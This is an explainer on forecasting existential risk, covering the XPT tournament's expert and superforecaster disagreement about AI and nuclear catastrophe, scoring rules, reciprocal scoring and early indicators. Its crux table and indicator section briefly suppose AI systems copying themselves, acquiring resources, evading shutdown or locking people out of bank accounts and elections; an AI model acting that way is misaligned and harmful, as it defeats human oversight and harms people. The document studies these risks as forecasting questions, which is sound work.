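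Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines the historical record, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1% a year, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. The 2024 experts' median works out at a 0.25% chance a year of a nuclear war that kills at least ten million people. If both that figure and the 1.1% were right, between a fifth and a quarter of nuclear wars would kill that many. With the superforecasters' median instead, the share would be only about one in 20.

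## Why experts and superforecasters disagree about existential risk

Experts have put the risk of a large nuclear war at two to five times the superforecasters' figure. They disagree even more about whether humanity will survive the century, and months of argument in the XPT hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute has since studied the disagreement more closely, focusing mainly on artificial intelligence (AI).

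### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, typically from university departments, research labs and think tanks (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Over four stages, participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

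The organisers rewarded accuracy on the nearer questions and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other participants forecast better. They could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the event, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians. A later post by the institute gives the medians for AI, where the experts are about 30 AI specialists.

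| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a tenth of humanity, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Death of a tenth of humanity, caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts was larger for earlier dates. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction by AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%) and 37 times for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%). So part of the dispute was about how soon the danger would arrive, although someone who answers 0.0001% may mean "no" rather than a precise probability.

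Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. This is odd if both sides were reasoning from shared evidence. Suppose a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.4% learns that a specialist who has read the same arguments puts it at 3%. Unless she thinks the specialist's judgement is worthless, she should treat the 3% as evidence and move towards it. The specialist should move towards her estimate for the same reason. If they started with the same prior and trusted each other's honesty and competence, they should end up close together.

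Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon show whether they are right. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence of bias, since an unbiased forecaster who expected dangerous AI in the 2040s would do the same. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

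The debate may also have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. McCluskey met no expert in the tournament who knew much about machine learning, and he thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the subject by then.

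### Eight weeks on one question

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

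Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers whom the organisers expected to give more than 10% and found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

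By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

The extreme definition explains only some of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

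The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger took this to mean that the groups disagree strongly about when AI will become dangerous.

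That can't be the whole explanation. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant annual risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their forecast for an existential catastrophe. They must also think that the annual risk will be higher after 2100, or that most of the bad outcomes would leave many survivors. Nobody has a track record with thousand-year forecasts, so the agreement may mean little.

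### Looking for a question that would settle it

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, participants estimated the chance that it would happen by 2030 and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. METR, in the first row below, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

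| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
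| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Most people who have studied a theoretical solution to alignment agree that it should work | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The METR question was one of the best for narrowing the gap between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap of 22.7 percentage points by 1.2 points, or about 5%. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if METR found these abilities, but the sceptics thought METR was very unlikely to find them.

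A coherent sceptic can't expect to change much. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance can give at most a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1%, because

10% × 1% = 0.1%,

which already uses up the whole estimate. Participants may also have imagined different versions of the same event. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might picture a system resisting a government's efforts to turn it off, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that only technically counts.

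The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat such a shift as a sign of important new evidence, but the study could not separate that from a wish to agree with peers. A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly remove the concerned group's worry but leave the sceptics' median forecast unchanged.

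### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions, presumably because it treats each deadline as a separate question. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

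Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that occurred. The first three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
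| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecasts by a factor of nearly four. The four results together would favour them by a factor of about 65 if they were independent, but they are far from independent, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology because they expected faster change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had also expected faster change in AI, where it made their forecasts less wrong than the superforecasters'.

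These results are weak evidence about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, so a forecaster could score well just by expecting little to happen. Predicting an AI's test scores is also a different task from predicting whether AI would try to kill people and whether people could stop it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because it's hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome.

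More of the XPT's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do, exists by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What AI progress has changed

AI has continued to advance faster than many forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that the Anthropic mathematician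 Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the community behind Lean, certified the proof as correct. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Superforecasters' predictions about AI's abilities have since caught up with the experts'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Forecasting the panel's opinion is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. Readers commenting on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting an earlier LEAP result that had blurred this distinction.

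Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The median superforecaster predicted that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the median expert predicted 2030. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours on this measure. METR reported in November that the length of tasks AI completes 50% of the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at 80% success grew as fast, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026.

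Faster AI progress would not necessarily bring the two groups' extinction forecasts together. In a survey after the XPT, the superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction by AI before 2100, which rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, so it was still six times as high. The 2023 collaboration included a question about AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but such a success would have raised the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe only to 0.12%.

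The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the LEAP panel about harm more directly. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the median expert. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, which were 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The two groups' similar forecasts for the smaller event don't show whether superforecasters have also moved closer to the experts on catastrophe.

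Other panels set a low threshold for catastrophe, which makes their results look more alarming than they are. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

### Testing the explanations

One possible explanation is that people who already fear a technology choose to study it. About 42% of the XPT's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats extinction by AI as a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks. LEAP's expert panel, which also includes economists and industry leaders, provides a rough check. Its forecast was 10%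 even assuming rapid progress, lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave in 2022 without that assumption. Self-selection therefore probably raised the XPT's expert figures.

Self-selection doesn't explain all of the worry about AI, and people who study a danger because it worries them may still be right about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, a much broader group than specialists in AI risk. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

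Perhaps experts know of mechanisms that generalists miss. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning these ideas may make people worried, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to learn them. The 2023 collaboration is a better test, because the sceptics spent weeks learning the arguments and could summarise most of them well, yet they barely changed their minds. Specific knowledge does sometimes help. McCluskey met a sceptic who couldn't see how AI could ever understand causes, and changed that person's view by pointing to Judea Pearl's research on causality. But experts don't consistently forecast better than generalists, even on AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest about AI test scores in 2023 in which forecasters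 guessed too low and experts guessed even lower.

The evidence is stronger that superforecasters extrapolate from past stability. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. This is the reference class problem again, as neither class is obviously right. Expecting little change works well on most questions, as the success of the no-change rule shows, but it fails when something new happens, and extinction would be the most extreme case. Alexander noticed that the XPT's two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data but disagreed about events that had never happened.

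The two sides also place the burden of proof differently. To the sceptics, extinction needs a long series of things to go wrong. Someone has to build a superintelligent AI, it has to turn against people, and it has to kill even those in the most remote places. To the concerned group, survival needs many things to go right, such as researchers solving alignment and companies resisting the pressure to hurry. Suppose there are five uncertain developments, each with an even chance of going well. If extinction requires all five to go badly, its probability is

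0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

If survival requires all five to go well, the probability of extinction is 97%.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics described the concerned group's best arguments, they left out its point about survival. The sceptics may therefore have understood the individual arguments better than how they fitted together. Another reader thought the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with the past and had to explain why one would come. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. No general rule settles this disagreement, so a forecaster has to ask, for each step in the argument, whether the danger would disappear if that step failed or could still arise in another way.

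General temperament matters too. XPT participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which knowledge of AI alone can't explain. The experts' median forecast for extinction was between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear weapons, although the gap in percentage points was more than five times as wide for AI. The similar ratios suggest a common cause. It might be a belief that societies cope badly with danger, or just a habit of writing larger numbers for small chances, which the "1 in X" experiment showed can make a large difference. For the death of a tenth of humanity, however, the ratio was 5.6 for AI and only 2 for nuclear weapons, so the disagreement also depends on the threat.

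Personality may explain part of the disagreement. The sceptics in the 2023 project spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so its organisers wondered whether the sceptics were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Both suggestions are untested, because no one gave the participants a personality test.

### Using both sets of numbers

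The accuracy results give no good reason to ignore either group. A reader who needs one figure for extinction by AI can take a weighted average of the XPT medians, which were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Equal weights give 1.7%. Weighting the experts three times as heavily gives 2.3%, and weighting the superforecasters three times as heavily gives 1.0%. These estimates differ by only a little more than a factor of two. Both medians date from 2022, and they could be wrong in the same direction.

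After reading the XPT results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. This was a modest change, given that the medians of the two groups were 3% or less. Alexander gave their forecasts less weight because the objections McCluskey had heard from other participants seemed poor. It is reasonable to discount a forecast for that reason, provided the reader checks the arguments for the higher figure just as strictly.

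For many decisions, the difference between the groups matters less than it seems. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the XPT's organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the experts gave the most to AI.

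## Testing forecasts before the event can settle them

If no nuclear catastrophe occurs by 2045, the outcome will favour the superforecasters' median forecast of 1% over the experts' 5% by a factor of only 1.04. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test such forecasts earlier. They check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other, pay people to predict other people's forecasts, and score forecasts of earlier events that might signal a coming catastrophe. Traders can also bet on the catastrophe itself.

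### How much data a score needs

A scoring rule grades a probability against what happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Some versions double this number. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

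| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if the event happens | Log score if nothing happens | Log score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −3.0 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 0.001% | Almost 0 | 0.99998 | Almost 0 | −11.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Minus infinity |

Both rules are proper, which means that people get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Suppose the right probability is 5% and someone says q. The expected Brier score is

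0.05 × (1 − q)² + 0.95 × q² = 0.0475 + (q − 0.05)².

If an event's true probability is 5%, a forecaster's expected Brier score is lowest, and so best, when they say 5%. Saying 1% instead adds 0.04², or 0.0016. Luck can easily hide a difference that small, since a forecast of 1% scores almost 0 if the event doesn't happen and 0.98 if it does.

The logarithmic score shows how many questions it would take to see past the luck. If 5% is right, saying 1% lowers the expected score by

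0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041.

This is also the average evidence each question provides, measured as the logarithm of the factor by which the results favour 5% over 1%. For the results to favour 5% by 20 to 1, the total has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 73 independent questions of the same kind.

If the probability of each event is 5% rather than 1%, 73 questions give only about a 50% chance of favouring 5% by at least 20 to 1. That would take four or more events, because four would favour 5% by about 36 to 1 but three by only 7 to 1. If 1% is right, it takes about 121 questions to favour it by 20 to 1. Telling 0.5% from 0.1% takes about 740.

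Each forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 covers about 20 years, so testing 73 of them in a row would take more than 14 centuries. A forecaster could be tested on 73 questions much sooner if they were about other rare events, such as coups or dam failures in the coming year. The results would show whether the forecaster can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance in general, but not whether their forecast of nuclear war is right.

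The choice of scoring rule matters most for the smallest probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, the Brier score hardly separates someone who said 1% from someone who said 0.001%, while the logarithmic score puts them far apart. For this reason, Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring in their 2022 paper on existential-risk tournaments. Under this rule, someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens can never recover, however good their other forecasts are. One careless zero can therefore ruin a good forecaster's score, so organisers need to set a minimum permitted probability or ask people to confirm any zero.

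Some researchers would penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates could do more harm. Karger and colleagues disagree, because this would reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk. They would rather collect honest probabilities and then let policymakers decide how cautious to be.

### Checking that forecasts fit together

Coherence checks test forecasts without needing an outcome. The organiser asks several related questions and looks for answers that can't all be right. The simplest checks use nested events. For example, the chance of a war in the next three years can't be lower than the chance of a war in any one of those years, and the chance of a war anywhere can't be lower than the chance of one in a particular region. People break these rules when they judge each question on its own and ignore how much time or territory it covers.

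Forecasts can pass this check and still look suspicious. In the XPT, the public's median chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity was 4% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These numbers rise with the deadline, as they must, but they imply an annual risk of about 0.5% up to 2030 and only 0.1% for the next 20 years. The superforecasters' answers of 0.5%, 1.8% and 4% imply a nearly steady risk of 0.04% to 0.07% a year. It seems more likely that many members of the public gave a smallish number without thinking much about the deadline than that they expected the danger to fall by four-fifths after 2030.

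Conditional forecasts must also be consistent with the overall forecast. If U is the catastrophe and C is an event that might lead to it, P(U) must be at least P(U given C) × P(C), since U might also happen without C. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a war between Russia and NATO, a 20% chance of a nuclear catastrophe if there is one, and a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe overall. The war alone would contribute 2%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, though the check can't show which. Raising the overall chance to exactly 2% would remove the contradiction but imply that a catastrophe could not start any other way.

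Even skilled forecasters make this mistake. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked superforecasters for conditional forecasts about AI, and many struggled at first to give coherent ones. The survey software tested each set of answers and asked for a revision if the set failed. The researchers then wrote to anyone whose final answers were still incoherent.

They later gave seven of the superforecasters a harder exercise. It listed all 16 combinations of four possible events and asked for the probability of each combination and the chance of human extinction by AI in that case. The 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the form displayed the overall chance of extinction implied by the answers. Five of the seven kept their earlier estimates of that overall chance. The other two roughly quadrupled theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%.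 The exercise may have changed their minds, but so may the news, since more than six months had passed.

The most revealing check on estimates of tiny probabilities is to ask the same question in two forms. The graduates answered 5% in one format and one in 15 million in the other. An organiser can also ask for the chance that the catastrophe will not happen, or for an annual rate as well as a total, and compare the answers.

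All these checks take little effort, and they work on language models as well as on people. A forecast that fails one gives us good reason to distrust it, but passing is only weak evidence of accuracy because coherent forecasts can still be far too high or too low.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser score forecasts before the outcome is known. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. Forecasters learn their scores within days, even if the question is about the year 2100.

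Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why rewarding forecasters for matching each other might produce honest work. They imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. The forecasters would win if all three wrote 0 without research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if two of them know that the third always does the modelling, they have to do it too to match that person's answer.

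This assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer, but on nuclear war they often don't. Scoblic and Samotsvety both thought carefully about a strike on London, and Scoblic's estimate was 16 times Samotsvety's.

The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for $100 prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group could win the same prizes in a lottery, regardless of their answers. The superforecasters competed for separate accuracy prizes.

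| Group | People | Median error, main measure | Median error, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are on a standardised scale where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against reality on the main measure, which used only each person's middle estimate. It did slightly worse (p = 0.03) on the second measure, which also used the high and low estimates. Both paid groups clearly beat the lottery group.

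The result is encouraging, but the conditions were much easier than in forecasts of catastrophe. The questions were less than four weeks from being settled, and none was about a tiny probability. More importantly, the superforecasters on the panel were trying to predict what would actually happen, because their own prizes depended on it. Participants who guessed the panel's forecasts were therefore indirectly predicting the events too. When two teams forecast extinction, each is trying to predict only the other team's forecasts.

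A second study by Karger and colleagues shows that two teams can agree and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, they asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how each of 13 policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months. Later research supported parts of their ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to their favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

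Forecasters may also hold back what they believe. After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 people who answered a questionnaire said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the average difference was only 15%. The researchers' own model shows when the difference could be larger. A forecaster in the model cares both about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. The best answer is then

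(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the other team) ÷ (α + π).

In the model, this equals the forecaster's own estimate because nobody has a reason to expect the others to disagree, but in nuclear forecasting people do have such reasons. An expert who believes the risk is 5% but expects the other team to say 1% would answer 3% if truth and the prize mattered equally to them, and 1.4% if the prize mattered nine times as much.

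Private knowledge raises the same difficulty, and Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address it. If each person on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it, so a forecaster who knows the fact should use it. A team of 12 has a 28% chance of missing it. If the fact is in a classified report on a rival's war plans, the chance of missing it may be close to 100%, and reciprocal scoring would then reward the one person who has read the report for ignoring it.

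The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might mean that good judges see less danger, since Karger and colleagues noted in 2022 that skill at predicting other forecasters is a useful sign of general forecasting talent. But the Forecasting Research Institute later found that accuracy on the XPT's first settled questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

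The pattern could also arise without any difference in judgement. If everyone assumes that other people think as they do, those whose own forecasts are near the median will predict it best. When the median forecast of catastrophe is 1%, a forecast can be at most one percentage point below it but many points above it, so the worst predictions will mostly come from people who gave high risks. If the whole group is too optimistic, its most pessimistic members will get the worst scores even if they are right. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

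They also propose a way to find out how much this matters. Organisers would pair each ordinary question with a reciprocal one and see how well the reciprocal forecasts predict events one year ahead, then two, and so on. Until somebody has done this over longer periods, reciprocal scoring is best seen as a way to get people to work hard on a question when they can't otherwise be rewarded for it. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that unrewarded forecasts may also have some value, since people with good records and no incentive to lean in one direction may simply give their honest opinion.

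### From scenarios to early indicators

Unlike the previous two methods, early indicators use new facts about the world, because they replace one distant question with several whose answers will be known within a few years.

Scenario planning is one source of candidates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes how planners pick the main uncertainties, imagine futures that combine them in different ways, and prepare for each. For nuclear risk, the uncertainties might be whether arms control recovers and whether China attacks Taiwan, which give four possible futures. Ten such uncertainties give 1,024 futures, more than anyone can prepare for. Forecasters can use probabilities to identify the likelier futures, but they become less accurate the further ahead they look.

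Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. For each imagined future, planners write a set of short-term questions whose answers would suggest that the world is heading that way. For a future in which arms control recovers, they might ask whether Russia and the United States will resume inspections next year or agree on a warhead limit within three years. Forecasters estimate the probability of each outcome, and planners track how those estimates change and what the answers are as they come in.

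Forecasts of events that might precede a catastrophe can produce evidence much faster than waiting for the catastrophe itself. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of fighting between Russia and NATO before 2030, and another gives 5%. No fighting would favour the lower forecast by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, while fighting would favour the higher one by a factor of four. Either result would separate the two forecasters more than 20 years without a catastrophe would separate forecasts of 1% and 5% for that whole period.

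A useful indicator has to be reasonably likely to occur and has to raise the estimated risk substantially if it does. Karger and colleagues compare a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo with a naval skirmish in the South China Sea. The attack would greatly raise estimates of extinction risk, but its probability might be below 0.001%, so forecasters would almost never learn anything by asking about it. The skirmish might have a probability of 1% to 10% but would hardly change the estimates.

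McCaslin and colleagues quantified this trade-off with a measure called the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score on the final question to improve once they know the indicator's outcome. They express it as a percentage of the maximum, which is the improvement expected from learning the answer to the final question itself.

For example, one superforecaster answered the final question, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with a probability of 0.1%. The indicator was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The superforecaster gave this only a 0.5% chance, but said that if it happened, the risk of extinction would rise to 10%.

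The indicator then accounts for 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the total risk. If it doesn't happen, the risk falls to about 0.05%. The gain from learning that it has happened is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.367,

and the same calculation for learning that it hasn't gives about 0.00015. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020.

The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is

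−0.001 × ln 0.001 − 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0079.

So this one question would provide about 25% of everything the person could hope to learn, which is an extraordinarily high score.

The same measure can rank indicators of nuclear risk. With the experts' medians from the 2024 survey, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan scores about 6% and a deliberate nuclear detonation 0.7%. The invasion scores higher because it is 25 times as likely, although the detonation would change the forecast more.

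To find good indicators, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction by AI, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. The organisers call the resulting diagram a conditional tree. An in-house team that included the interviewers later worked out the exact wording and produced 75 forecasting questions.

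Eight superforecasters then rated each question after about a minute's thought. The researchers used these ratings, along with others from colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to narrow the list. The superforecasters answered 13 of the questions in more detail, and most of them also answered ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.10). The best interview question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without provoking an effective response. It scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform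 question.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Popular platform questions are often interesting for their own sake, and nobody had chosen them as signs of extinction. Most of the interview questions had already passed a first round of ratings in which the same eight superforecasters took part. Single opinions also had a large effect. The question about people losing access to their money and votes averaged 3.6%, but would have averaged about 0.5% without the superforecaster who gave it 25%.

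Experts and superforecasters also interpreted some indicators very differently. One question asked whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070. The experts rated it the most informative question, at 14.7%, and thought a "yes" would raise the risk by half. The superforecasters rated it at 0.4%, and on average a "yes" would have lowered their risk estimate by a fifth. They may have assumed that a world with no aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all. An organiser who tracked this question as a warning sign would need to say which group's interpretation they were using.

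A more serious limitation is that an indicator tests only part of a forecast. If fighting breaks out between Russia and NATO, we learn who predicted it better, but not whether it triples the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, as the experts think. That estimate is still a judgement about something that has never happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again after 2030 to see whether they change their forecasts as they said they would. This would test how well people predict their own changes of mind, but not whether their new forecasts are right.

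Interviews and question writing also took a lot of work, and the experts were less keen on rating questions than on inventing them. The researchers think future versions could use shorter interviews, fewer questions and help from language models. They have not yet tried the method on nuclear policy.

### Betting on a catastrophe

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. People usually read a price of 22 cents as a 22% probability. Anyone who thinks the price is too low can profit by buying, and anyone who thinks it is too high can buy the opposite contract, which pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. This works fairly well for elections, but for catastrophes several things push the price away from the probability.

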